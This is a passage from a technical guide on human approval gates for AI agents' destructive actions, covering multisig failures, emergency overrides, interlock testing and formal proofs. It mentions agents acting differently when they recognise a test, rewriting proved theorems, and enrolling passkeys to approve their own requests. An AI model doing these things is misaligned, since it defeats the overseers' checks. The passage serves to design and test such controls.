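The attackers didn't need the keys, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals for them. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that exchanges keep some of their money in wallets that can pay customers without human involvement. One of Binance's wallets had made 18.9 million outgoing payments, too many for anyone to have approved each by hand. These withdrawals probably had no human quorum to defeat. The minimal coalition was whoever could give instructions to the signing service.

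Whether or not Binance had split its keys, splitting them among automated signers would not have helped if every signer trusted that service. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the service and, independently, a 1% chance of taking over each signer. With one signer, the chance of a theft is about 2%. If any two of three signers are enough to approve a transfer, it falls to about 1.03%, and with five of nine it is barely above 1%. Adding signers removes nearly all the risk from compromised signers, but the 1% risk from the service remains. Bybit's three human signers had a similar problem because they all relied on the same web page.

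The remedy is to give the signers something independent to check. Each signer could compare a withdrawal with the customer's own signed request, obtained from somewhere other than the service that asks for the signature. The signers could also require human approval once the total paid out passes a limit. Donnelly estimates that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. With a limit of $50 million an hour, the attackers could have taken less than 1% of what they took in that time. The limit would sometimes delay honest customers on busy days. The signers have to enforce it themselves, because an attacker who controls the service could switch off a limit kept there.

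Four months earlier, a study from Japan's financial regulator (JFSA, 2026) had described controls "that extend beyond the management of signing keys" as indispensable for cryptocurrency exchanges, citing a rise in attacks and problems with outside suppliers. A gate for an AI agent needs such controls too. If three programs hold the shares and all of them sign when one approval server sends the command, the company should treat the gate as having one holder.

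### Emergency overrides

Many organisations have an *emergency override*, a route that deliberately skips some of the usual approvals, because waiting for them can make the damage worse. Suppose Ines discovers at three in the morning that someone is copying customer records out of billing, while the other approvers, Tomas and Ruth, are asleep. If she needed a second approval to act, the copying would continue while she waited.

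An override is also a route, so the inventory should include it. If Ines can use it to delete a database, then {Ines} is a minimal coalition with one approver. The company should word the exception precisely enough to test. It could claim, for example, that every deletion has two approvals except under the override, when it has one and everyone else is alerted immediately.

Asking what the emergency requires often makes the exception unnecessary. Ines needs to stop the copying, and she can do that by disconnecting the database from the network. If she turns out to be wrong, she can reconnect it in the morning. An override that only allows reversible actions lets one person respond quickly. Deletion can still require two people, because few emergencies require destroying data before a colleague is awake to approve it.

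An override that has to cover an irreversible action needs tighter limits than the gate. It should work only for named people, on named systems and for a short time, and the agent should not be able to open it. If the gate breaks down, the override should stay closed until a person decides to open it. If an outage opened it automatically, anyone who could cause an outage could get past the gate.

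How often people use the override matters too. If engineers make 60 deletions a year and send 12 through the override because it is faster, a fifth of the deletions lack a second approval. An attacker who can choose between the two routes will choose the easier one every time, so the risk from an attacker is higher than a fifth. Frequent use is a sign that the gate is too slow, and the company should fix the gate before people come to depend on the override.

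The override needs its own tests, since a test of the gate doesn't cover it. On a decoy database, the tester can open the override and confirm that it works, since people will rely on it in an emergency. The tester should then try an action outside the override's limits and try again after it expires. Both attempts should fail. The tester should also ask both engineers, Tomas and Ruth, whether they received the alert within minutes.

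Account recovery is easy to overlook because people rarely call it an override. If Tomas and Ruth both lose their phones, someone has to enrol new ones, and whoever can do that alone can enrol two phones of their own and produce a quorum. Replacing an approver's key should therefore require at least as many people as the gate does, a delay, and a notice to the approver's old contact details. Split keys have the same weakness if the company keeps a complete copy of the key in a safe in case the engineers lose their shares, because anyone who can open the safe can sign alone. Backing up each share in a different place, under a different person's control, avoids this.

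## What a periodic interlock test can show

Suppose a company tests its gate on the first Monday of every quarter. A tester uses the agent's credentials to request the deletion of a decoy database, first with no approvals, then with one, then with one valid approval and one that has expired. The gate refuses each time. The tester records a pass, and the managers conclude that, at least until the next test, nobody can delete a database without two approvals.

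This is a *periodic interlock test*, a scheduled trial that tries to operate the gate without the required approvals and checks that it refuses. (An interlock is any mechanism that blocks an action until some condition holds.) The tester saw three refusals. To conclude that no route lets an unapproved deletion through, the managers need five premises:

1. The tests covered every route to the deletion.
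2. The test conditions matched real use.
3. Any fault on a tested route would have shown itself when the tester tried it.
4. Nothing changes before the next test.
5. Nobody adapts to the schedule.

If each of the five premises has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 77%. A company can strengthen each premise, though in different ways. The strongest argument for relying on tests at all comes from industrial safety, where engineers test equipment that sits idle until an emergency.

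### Faults that stay hidden until a test

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years. If it rusts in place, nothing looks wrong until it has to close. This is a *dormant fault*, which has no visible effect until someone needs the equipment or tests it. Engineers find such faults with a *proof test*, in which they make the safeguard act and repair whatever fails. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software, includes formulas for how much protection proof testing gives.

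A gate is idle most of the time too. Suppose deleting billing-archive requires two approvals, each checked by a separate program, and the database accepts the deletion only if both programs report a valid approval. A check is broken if it reports an approval that nobody gave. Let λ be the rate at which each check breaks, and T the time between tests. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between tests, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next test exposes it. Each check is therefore broken for λT/2 of the time. If each check breaks once in ten years (λ = 0.1 per year) and is tested quarterly (T = 0.25 years), it is broken for 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or 1.25%, of the time.

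The formulas in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) also allow for repair times and for faults that the equipment detects by itself. Without those, they reduce to four short expressions, where β is the share of faults that break both checks at once, here 10%:

| What is broken | Formula | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One particular check | λT/2 | 1.25% |
| Either check | λT | About 2.5% |
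| Both checks, through separate faults | (λT)²/3 | About 0.02% |
| Both checks, through one shared fault | βλT/2 | 0.125% |

The gate is meant to require two approvals, but if either check is broken, one real approval is enough. The relevant figure for the gate condition is therefore 2.5%. The much smaller figures are for a deletion with no approvals, which requires both checks to be broken. The figure for two separate faults is a third higher than 1.25% squared because the two checks are each most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test.

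A gate that checks for two approvals will refuse a request with neither as long as one of the checks works, so that trial can't reveal a single broken check. To find one, the tester has to submit one request that lacks only the first approval and another that lacks only the second.

The value of λ needs some care, because software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. But engineers edit permissions, install new releases and enrol new approvers, and for a gate, λ is mostly the rate at which such changes break a check. A company can estimate it from its own records, so that four faults in ten checks over four years would give 0.1 per check per year. Using a figure from elsewhere is riskier. AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, used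 one generic failure rate for all software events in its safety analysis. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) compare this to assuming that every kind of car failure happens equally often.

### One fault that breaks both checks

In the table, shared faults account for about six times as much risk of an unapproved deletion as separate ones, even though only one fault in ten is shared. Both programs may use the same list of approvers, the same clock or the same code for verifying signatures, and an error in any of these is a common cause of failure in both. A third check that used the same list and clock would leave the 0.125% risk from shared faults unchanged, just as adding signers that all trust one service doesn't reduce the risk from that service.

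β is hard to know for a particular gate. The 61508 Association reports that engineers typically take the most cautious standard value without evaluating their own system. Testing may not reveal it either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program, each failing once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if the true rate of joint failure were one in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times higher, a year of testing would still probably show none. A better approach is to list everything the checks share and remove what the company can. The draft third edition of part 2 of the standard adds requirements on common causes, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

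Staggering the tests also reduces the risk. If the tester tries one check at the start of each quarter and the other halfway through, a shared fault lasts half as long on average, because whichever test comes first exposes it. The risk falls from 0.125% to about 0.06% with the same number of tests. This works only if whoever finds a fault in one check inspects the other straight away. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes formulas for testing checks together and at staggered times.

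### Routes that the test leaves out

All these figures assume that the test finds every fault. A company that has put its gate at the database and made a route inventory has good reason to think the test finds nearly all of them, because the tester can try every listed route with that route's credentials. But the inventory may be missing routes, and the test of a listed route may be incomplete.

The 61508 Association works through an example with a shutdown valve. In the usual proof test, someone closes the valve, times the closure and inspects the valve visually. The test doesn't check whether the closed valve leaks, and leaks make up 15% of the valve's failures, so it covers 85%. That figure is generous, because it includes 18% of failures, of an unspecified kind, that the analyst assumes an inspection would find. With perfect tests, the system would reduce the risk of an accident by a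 factor of 717, but allowing for realistic, incomplete tests throughout the system lowers that factor to 295.

The same calculation works for a gate. If c is the share of faults that the regular test can find, and T₂ is the time between complete reviews that find the rest, a check is broken for a fraction

$$
\lambda\left(c\,\frac{T}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{T_2}{2}\right)
$$

of the time. With 85% coverage, quarterly tests and a complete review every four years, this is 4.1%, not 1.25%. Testing monthly would reduce it only to 3.4%, because the extra tests miss the same faults as before. Keeping the quarterly tests and holding the complete review every year would reduce it to 1.8%.

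A company that wants to improve its testing should therefore first ask which faults the test would miss. It can list the ways the gate could fail, mark those the test would expose, and add trials for the rest. To cover failures that nobody thought of, designers need proof or an exhaustive search of the gate's possible states.

### When the test differs from real use

The quarterly test runs on the live gate, with the agent's real credentials and a decoy that has the same access rules as billing-archive. Making the test much more realistic would be hard without risking real data. It still differs from real use in how people and programs behave, and a difference of this kind led to patient deaths in the Therac-25 accidents.

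On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays when she meant electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine gave the patient a massive overdose. Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing it and could not reproduce the error message the operator had seen. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made a similar correction, and the machine gave another patient an overdose. Both patients died.

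Leveson and Turner recount that the centre's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription within about eight seconds, as a practised operator would. Even then, an AECL engineer using the right machine and the right kind of entry couldn't reproduce it until the physicist told him to work faster.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students began to use it, because students made mistakes that trained staff didn't. The centre's physicist eventually traced the blown fuses to the fault. A company could ask people who have never used the gate to try it, since experienced testers tend to enter requests in the expected way.

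Requests to a gate are also likely to arrive faster in real use than in a test. A person testing the gate may send one request a minute, while an agent can send hundreds. To reproduce real conditions, the company can record a busy day's requests and replay them at full speed against a copy of the gate, with some of the approvals removed. The copy needs the same software version and settings as the live gate, because otherwise its refusals don't show that the live gate would also refuse.

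### A fault on one pass in 256

The case for trusting a test that uses the right route at the right speed is that software is more consistent than people. If a gate blocks an unapproved request today, the same program should block it tomorrow, and the tester can easily see whether the decoy still exists.

But a program's response can depend on more than the request. In January 1987, another Therac-25 gave an overdose to a patient in Yakima, Washington. Before each treatment, the software was supposed to check the position of a turntable that held the parts for controlling the beam. It skipped the check if a stored number was zero, which meant that no check was needed. While the operator prepared the treatment, the set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to the number on each pass. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on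 every 256th pass. The overdose happened when the operator pressed a button while the number was zero and the turntable was in the wrong position.

Leveson and Turner write that AECL's first tests indicated the machine was "working perfectly", and that its investigators could not reproduce the overdose. This is unsurprising, because a trial that lands on a random pass has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the fault. A tester would need 766 such trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, whereas a run of 256 consecutive passes is certain to include the skipped check.

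Even those trials could miss the fault, because the skipped check does no harm when the turntable is in the right place. The test has to combine a skipped check with a misplaced turntable, as the passage reprinted from Leveson and Turner shows. If the turntable were misplaced in a random tenth of the trials, the tester would need about 7,700 of them. It is much quicker to misplace it deliberately and then run 256 passes in a row.

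Testers often restart the software before each trial to keep trials separate, but this could make the test worse. If a counter starts from the same number each time, they may keep repeating the first pass and never reach the 256th. A gate may also keep a request number or a list of used approvals that eventually fills up. The tester should find out what the gate stores between requests and run sequences long enough to reach its limits. Finding faults that depend on the order of overlapping events requires the controlled tests for races.

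A trial can pass for the wrong reason. If a network error or a misspelled decoy name stops the deletion, the gate can seem to have refused it even if its approval check is broken. To check for this, the tester can submit the deletion with two valid approvals and confirm that it runs, then restore the decoy and submit the same deletion with one approval missing. If only the first request succeeds, the missing approval is very probably why the second failed.

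### How many clean trials are enough

If the gate wrongly accepts a fraction p of improper requests, the chance that it refuses all of n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$
p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
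| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A gate with a failure rate above the one shown would have failed at least one trial more than 95% of the time. With three trials a quarter, a company would need seven quarterly tests to reach 20 trials, and even if its gate passed them all, it might still accept about one improper request in seven. The centre at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first accident. By the same formula, 500 patients without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 0.6% per patient.

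Testing the most critical software to the reliability it needs would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have less than a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours, as aircraft controls might. If it handles ten inputs a second and testing runs at the same speed, the expected test time is more than a million years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

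Butler and Finelli mention one exception, which they set aside because it doesn't apply to real-time systems. A system that handles only one input a month, but that testers can try every tenth of a second, would need just 16 days of testing. An approval gate is also used rarely and can be tested quickly. If a gate handles 60 deletion requests a year, and the company wants at most a 1% chance of a wrongful deletion in ten years even if every request is improper, the gate would need about 179,000 clean trials. An automated test running one trial a second could finish them in about 50 hours, so the number of trials is not the main obstacle for a gate.

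The main obstacle is choosing the trials, because the formula assumes they are a random sample of the requests the gate will meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state the same condition for predicting reliability from tests in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and add that a prediction for one setting can't be carried over to another. A company usually has very few real examples of improper requests to sample from, and sending the same one 179,000 times is closer to running one trial than 179,000.

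No number of random trials can put a limit on the risk from an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose requests at random. If one request in a million gets through the gate, 179,000 random trials have only a 16% chance of including such a request. An attacker who finds one can succeed on every attempt.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider how long a clean record should last. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

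$$
\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}
$$

After one clean year, the chance of another is only 50%, and the chance of a clean quarter is 80%. An observer with other good evidence, such as a very simple design, can be more confident, but mostly because of that evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to show that a system will probably run for a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, has to more or less believe it before the test begins.

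### What changes before the next test

A careful company can keep the gate's software very stable. The software is small, and if each release needs two approvals, months may pass without a release. For the software alone, it can be reasonable to assume that nothing changes between tests.

The rest of the system is less stable. A new administrator, a restored backup or a change in the approver list can open a route around the gate the day after a test. Based on the earlier figures, a check that has just passed has about a 2.5% chance of breaking before the next quarterly test.

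Repairs count as changes too, so if a gate fails a trial and a developer fixes it, the count of clean trials should start again. The earlier trials are not a random sample of the new program's behaviour. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no upper limit on how much less reliable a bad fix can make a system, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair that removes one of these faults and adds a more common one makes the software less reliable.

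AECL's history shows the danger of trusting a fix too early. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company modified its machines and told customers that its analysis showed safety improving by at least five orders of magnitude. The machine in Yakima had these modifications when it overdosed a patient that December, more than a year before the accident with the counter. Leveson and Turner report that, because of the company's figure, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could be at fault. The US Food and Drug Administration later insisted that AECL test rigorously after every modification.

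The same rule applies to a gate, which needs testing after each relevant change as well as on a regular schedule. Shorter intervals help when nobody recognises a change as relevant. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests cuts the share of time that each check is broken from 1.25% to 0.4%, as long as the test can find the fault.

### People who know the date

Most faults arise by accident, and their timing doesn't depend on the test schedule. A fixed schedule therefore works well for such faults. Managers can also easily see when someone has skipped a test.

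However, a person who wants to avoid the gate can plan around the test schedule. If they open a route around the gate for a week in the middle of each quarter and close it before the next test, the quarterly test will never detect it. Honest staff can also distort the results. If engineers tidy up the permissions because a test is coming, the tester sees the gate at its best, and the company learns little about the other twelve weeks of the quarter.

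If the test falls on a random day in each quarter, a route that opens only briefly is no longer certain to be missed, but it probably still will be. A route that is open for one week in thirteen has about an 8% chance of being open on the day of the test, and four such tests a year would catch it about 27% of the time. Random days also make some gaps between tests longer than a quarter, which raises the share of time that each check is broken from 1.25% to about 1.5%. An automated daily test would catch any route it covers that stays open for at least a day. To catch shorter openings, the company needs a record of every change in permissions, kept where the people who make the changes can't edit it.

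The AI agent might also behave differently if it recognised a test. An interlock test can avoid this if the tester sends the requests directly with the agent's credentials. If the tester instead asks the agent to attempt a forbidden deletion and the agent declines, the request never reaches the gate, and the tester learns nothing about whether the gate would have refused it.

### Safeguards that tests leave disabled

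In the early hours of 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank's gauge stuck, so the control room's alarms did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol rose too high, but it didn't work. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the explosion that followed injured over 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days.

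The switch's failure was connected with its test. Staff could raise a lever on the switch to imitate a full tank, and afterwards had to return the lever to its working position and padlock it. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the UK regulators' report on the causes, the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After each periodic test, the lever was either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into one.

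Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, warns that a switch in this state can appear to work when staff test it and still fail in normal use. Raising the lever tested the alarm circuit, but the fault was the lever's position after the test, which someone had to check by looking.

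The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a better-known but weaker example. When the emergency pumps started, a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had closed those valves for a test two days earlier, but investigators never established whether the valves were still closed because staff forgot to reopen them. They also found that the eight minutes without this water had no significant effect on the outcome.

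Testing an approval gate can leave faults behind in similar ways. If a tester enrols a volunteer as a temporary approver and forgets to remove them, the gate will count an unauthorised person's approval. If a developer exempts requests labelled "test" from the approval check, anyone who can add that label can bypass the check. Comparing the gate's settings before and after the test would reveal both faults. After removing every temporary setting, the tester should also send one last improper request through the normal route.

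These risks limit how much a company gains from testing more often. Suppose each test has a chance q of leaving a check broken until the next one, and also takes the check out of service for a time d. The check is then unavailable for roughly

$$
\frac{\lambda T}{2} + q + \frac{d}{T}
$$

of the time. More frequent tests reduce the first term, leave the second unchanged and increase the third. Leaving q aside, the best interval is √(2d/λ). If λ is 0.1 a year and each test disables the check for an hour, that is about 17 days. Daily tests would leave the gate without the check for an hour in every 24, which is far worse than testing quarterly.

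If the tester uses a decoy and never disables the live gate, d is zero, and daily tests become worthwhile. The most important term is then q, the chance that a test leaves a fault behind. If q is 1%, the check is broken about 1% of the time however often the company tests it. If a final inspection catches nine in ten of these mistakes, that falls to 0.1%.

### What a pass does establish

One unapproved deletion of the decoy proves that there is a way to delete without approval. A pass can't be as conclusive, but it supports a narrower claim, which the company should write down in full. For example, the company could write, "On 4 January, this version of the gate, with these settings, refused a deletion through the agent's normal route when either approval was missing, and ran the same deletion when both were present." If the trials were a random sample of realistic requests, the company can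 add an upper limit on the failure rate for requests of that kind.

A periodic test is still useful. If the gate blocks the action when the tester withholds each approval in turn, the tester has ruled out a check that accepts every request, along with any other fault the trials would have exposed. On the earlier figures, the chance that at least one of the two checks has such a fault is about 5% just before a quarterly test. It falls to almost zero after a pass and starts to rise again the same day.

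## Checking every state of the gate by model and proof

A test tries only some of the requests a gate might receive. To show that the gate never runs a deletion without the required approvals, a designer has to rule out every way that could happen, including ways nobody has thought of. Real software is usually too complicated for this, so the designer writes a *model*, a simplified but exact description of the gate, and has a computer check every state of the model.

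A *state* is a complete description of the model at one moment, such as "Ruth's request is open, and only Ines has approved it". A *transition* is a single step from one state to another, such as Tomas approving. An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every state the model can reach. To show that something never happens, the designer writes "this has not happened" as an invariant and checks that it holds.

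### A gate with 324 states

Suppose the gate on billing-archive follows the stricter rule that nobody may approve a request from an agent they direct. The model can then treat each request as coming from one of the three engineers. Each engineer has not acted, has approved, or has withdrawn an approval, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The request has one of four statuses (open, refused, expired or executed) and one of three possible requesters, so the model has 27 × 4 × 3 = 324 states.

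| Transition | When it can happen |
|---|---|
| An engineer approves | The request is open and the engineer has not acted |
| An engineer withdraws an approval | The request is open and the engineer has approved |
| The request becomes refused or expired | The request is open |
| The gate runs the deletion | The request is open and both engineers other than the requester have approved |

For this model, the gate condition becomes

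$$
s = \text{executed}\ \Rightarrow\ |\{\, i \neq r : a_i = \text{approved} \,\}| \ge 2
$$

where s is the status, r is the requester and a_i is what engineer i has done. The model takes the rest of the condition for granted: it has only three approvers and one action, and an executed request can't run again.

A *model checker* is a program that searches for states that break an invariant. It starts from the three states in which a request is open and nobody has acted. It follows every possible transition from those states and from each new state it finds, and stops when it finds no more. Here it reaches 252 states. The 72 states it never reaches are exactly those in which the deletion has run without both approvals, so the invariant holds. The checker also reaches nine states in which the deletion has run properly, so the gate does not satisfy the invariant merely by never running anything.

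Suppose a developer writes the last rule as "at least two engineers have approved" and forgets to exclude the requester. The checker finds a bad state three steps from the start: Ruth approves her own request, Tomas approves it, and the gate runs the deletion. The gate can reach 12 such states in all. The quarterly test in the previous section would have missed this fault, because the tester only withheld approvals or let one expire, and never had a requester approve.

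The model also treats counting the approvals and running the deletion as one step, which real software may not do. If the designer adds a fifth status, "counted", the model has 405 states. The checker then finds the race in which Ines withdraws her approval after the count and the gate runs the deletion anyway. Repeated trials would almost never hit this fault, but the checker finds it in five steps. The checker could not have found the fault in the 324-state model, which has no moment between the count and the deletion.

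Models grow quickly as designers add detail, so designers usually fix a model's size to keep it small. With ten approvers, the original model has about 2.4 million states, and with three separate requests at once it has about 34 million. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for a gate that scores the risk of each request, passed a check with two agents, four capabilities, three resources and a ledger of at most five entries. The basic model left out the parts of the risk score that depend on context and history. A result like this doesn't cover a third agent or the missing parts of the score. Small checks are still worthwhile because many design faults need only two or three participants to appear, as the faulty approval rule did.

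### Proof for any number of approvers

A single proof can cover any number of approvers and required approvals. Suppose the gate has n approvers and requires k approvals from people other than the requester. The invariant holds at the start because the request is open and nothing has run. Approving, withdrawing, refusing and expiring all leave the deletion unexecuted. The only transition that executes it requires k approvals, and no transition is possible after that, so nobody can withdraw an approval. Every transition therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds in every state the model can reach, for any n and k.

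Designers write longer proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains how this works in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each proof establishes exactly the statement it is supposed to, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

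Finding the proof can be harder than checking it. Suppose the developer fixes the race by blocking withdrawals once the gate has counted the approvals. The gate is now correct, but the simple proof fails because the invariant allows a state in which the status is "counted" but nobody has approved. From that state, the next step would run the deletion. The gate can never reach it, but proving this requires a second invariant, that k valid approvals exist whenever the status is "counted". In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents look for these extra invariants. They propose one, use a model checker to find a counterexample, and revise it. A separate proof system checks the final result.

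If an AI agent can write proofs, the company has to protect the statements being proved from changes by the agent. *L3M*, the agent system written in Lean, won't build if a change breaks one of its theorems, but it will build if the change rewrites the theorem. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) bars agents from changing the trusted specifications or adding assumptions to a finished proof. An agent that finds a statement unprovable has to propose a correction for a human to review. For the gate on billing-archive, changing the invariant should need two approvals, as changing the list of approvers does.

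### Proofs that name their assumptions

The 324-state model has no attacker. *Protocol proof* adds an attacker who can read and send messages, and checks whether any sequence of messages breaks the guarantee. Kodathala and colleagues did this for their approval gateway with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. In their model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every action, writes every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can open any number of sessions.

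The researchers checked 53 statements, called lemmas, across models of the gateway and six weaker designs. Some lemmas were meant to be false, because an analysis that finds no attack on a weak design is probably faulty. All 53 gave the expected result, and the full run took about three minutes. The researchers also confirmed that the gateway's model could execute approved actions, so its guarantees were not true merely because nothing ever ran.

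The strongest guarantee is that an action runs only if the human approved that action. It depends on three hypotheses, and when Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack.

| Hypothesis | Attack without it | How a company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The approver decides from the trusted part of the card | The approver believes the agent's description of a small payment and signs a large one | Plant requests whose explanation doesn't match the action |
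| Only the device's holder can enrol a person's first passkey | The agent enrols a passkey in that person's name and approves its own requests | Try to enrol a passkey for a test user without their device |
| The approval page shows the action that the phone signs | The page shows one action and has the phone sign another | Compare the digests on a separate computer |

The Bybit theft fits the last row. A proof of signature binding could have been entirely correct and the money would still have gone.

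Some of the gateway's guarantees don't need all three hypotheses. The proof that each approval leads to at most one execution needs none of them, and the proof that the person's device signed the exact action needs only the one about enrolment. A company can therefore see which guarantees still hold if, for example, an attacker takes over the approval page. The model covers a single approver, so a 2-of-3 gate would need at least one more hypothesis, that the keys belong to different people.

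*L3M* applies the same idea to running software. It labels each of its main claims with what the claim's proof depends on, which can be Lean's kernel alone, compiled code, or a named assumption about the outside world. For example, the proof that L3M can undo a file edit assumes that Git, which stores the old version, returns the same bytes it saved. L3M derives the labels from the proofs, so a developer can't omit an assumption by mistake.

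The exact wording of a theorem still needs careful reading. One of L3M's theorems establishes that, under the default settings, no agent can skip review of an irreversible action that no permission limits in advance. This does not establish the gate condition, because the reviewer is a language model, and L3M consults a human only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. In its tests, only 2.4% of reviewed calls reached that point. L3M also has no theorem about the safety of a whole session. Its proofs cover individual checks, and it argues only informally that they work together.

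### Where checking becomes impossible or too slow

A company might want a program that reads any system's permission rules and determines whether the agent could ever gain the right to delete billing-archive. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no program can answer this kind of question for every system. In their model, a table records which rights each user or program has over each object. Commands can test for rights, add or remove them, and create new users and objects. They asked whether a right can *leak*, meaning appear somewhere in the table where it wasn't before.

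Their proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each user stands for one cell of the program's memory, and the rights in the table record what the cell contains. The commands copy the program's steps, and a particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will reach that state, so none can determine for every system whether the right will leak.

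The proof relies on creating new users to provide unlimited memory. Without commands that create users or objects, the table has only finitely many possible states, so a program can always find the answer in principle. Harrison and colleagues showed that this could still take impractically long. They saw the result as a reason to study restricted or individual systems, not to give up on verification. In the same year, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security a program can check in time proportional to the system's size.

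The gate on billing-archive is another restricted case, with three named approvers and a short list of transitions. An agent that can create other agents and invent new permissions for them is closer to the general case. A designer can therefore make a gate easier to check by fixing the list of approvers and preventing the agent from changing anyone's permissions.

Checking can be slow even with a fixed set of people. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) studied systems that give people permissions through roles such as "accountant". They proved that it is *coNP-complete* to check that no group of fewer than k people holds all the permissions needed for a task. This problem is closely related to looking for minimal coalitions that are too small. A program can quickly confirm that a given group holds all the permissions, but no known method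 can quickly show, in every case, that no such group exists.

The difficulty depends mostly on k, the number of people a rule requires. In a company with 1,000 employees, a rule that requires two people needs only 1,000 checks, one for each person who might be able to act alone. A rule that requires three people means checking 499,500 pairs. A rule that requires six means checking about 8 trillion groups of five, which would take about three months at a million groups a second. Most approval gates require two or three people, so they are easy to check. Better algorithms can help with harder cases. Tan and Ray (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, found that a newer access-control model has a coNP-complete safety problem under mild assumptions, but gave an algorithm that, in realistic cases, is much faster than trying every possibility.

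Li and colleagues also describe a fault that a check of current permissions misses. Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. The company then removes that permission and lets him authorise payments instead, so he can authorise payment for his own order. He never has both permissions at once, so every snapshot of the system looks safe. A model has to include enough history to catch this, so the 324-state model records who made the request.

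Published proofs can also contain mistakes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about a special case where each command performs a single operation. This is a good reason to have a computer check the proof that a gate works, even when experts have read it.

### Languages that keep rules checkable

Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what, limits what a rule can express so that programs can analyse the rules. According to *Cedar* (2024), a verified tool translates the rules into a restricted form of logic in which a program can always determine whether two versions would treat any request differently. A company that has rewritten its rules can therefore check whether the new version allows and refuses exactly the same requests as the old one, including requests that no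 tester tried.

This kind of check is useful because small changes to rules can have surprising effects. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example of an agent that may delete object A once and object B once. The software searches the permissions in order, and the first allows one deletion of B, while the second allows one deletion of A. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object and the agent then deletes A, this uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Widening a permission has therefore blocked a legitimate task as well as allowing a forbidden one.

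Agenra's checks test whether a change would break legitimate work. Of 51 changes the researchers wrote, the checks certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of actions working and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps all legitimate work possible but also lets the agent send the report twice.

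### Whether the proof covers the real gate

The main objection is that the proof covers a model, while the company runs software on a network, with people approving requests. The 324-state model satisfies the gate condition even if the real gate has the race between counting and deletion. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' stored memory, acknowledges that Lean's kernel doesn't certify that its model matches a deployed system. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Lean confirms that each permission works only once in the model, but not that a real approval service keeps its records correctly.

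The assumptions may also include the part most likely to fail. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) express rules much like the gate condition as invariants. One is that no agent gets authority to act unless a set of evaluators approves. They assume that the system intercepts every action and that nobody has compromised the components that enforce the rules. Bypass is impossible under those assumptions, but a company with a forgotten administrator account doesn't meet them, and the proof can't reveal the account.

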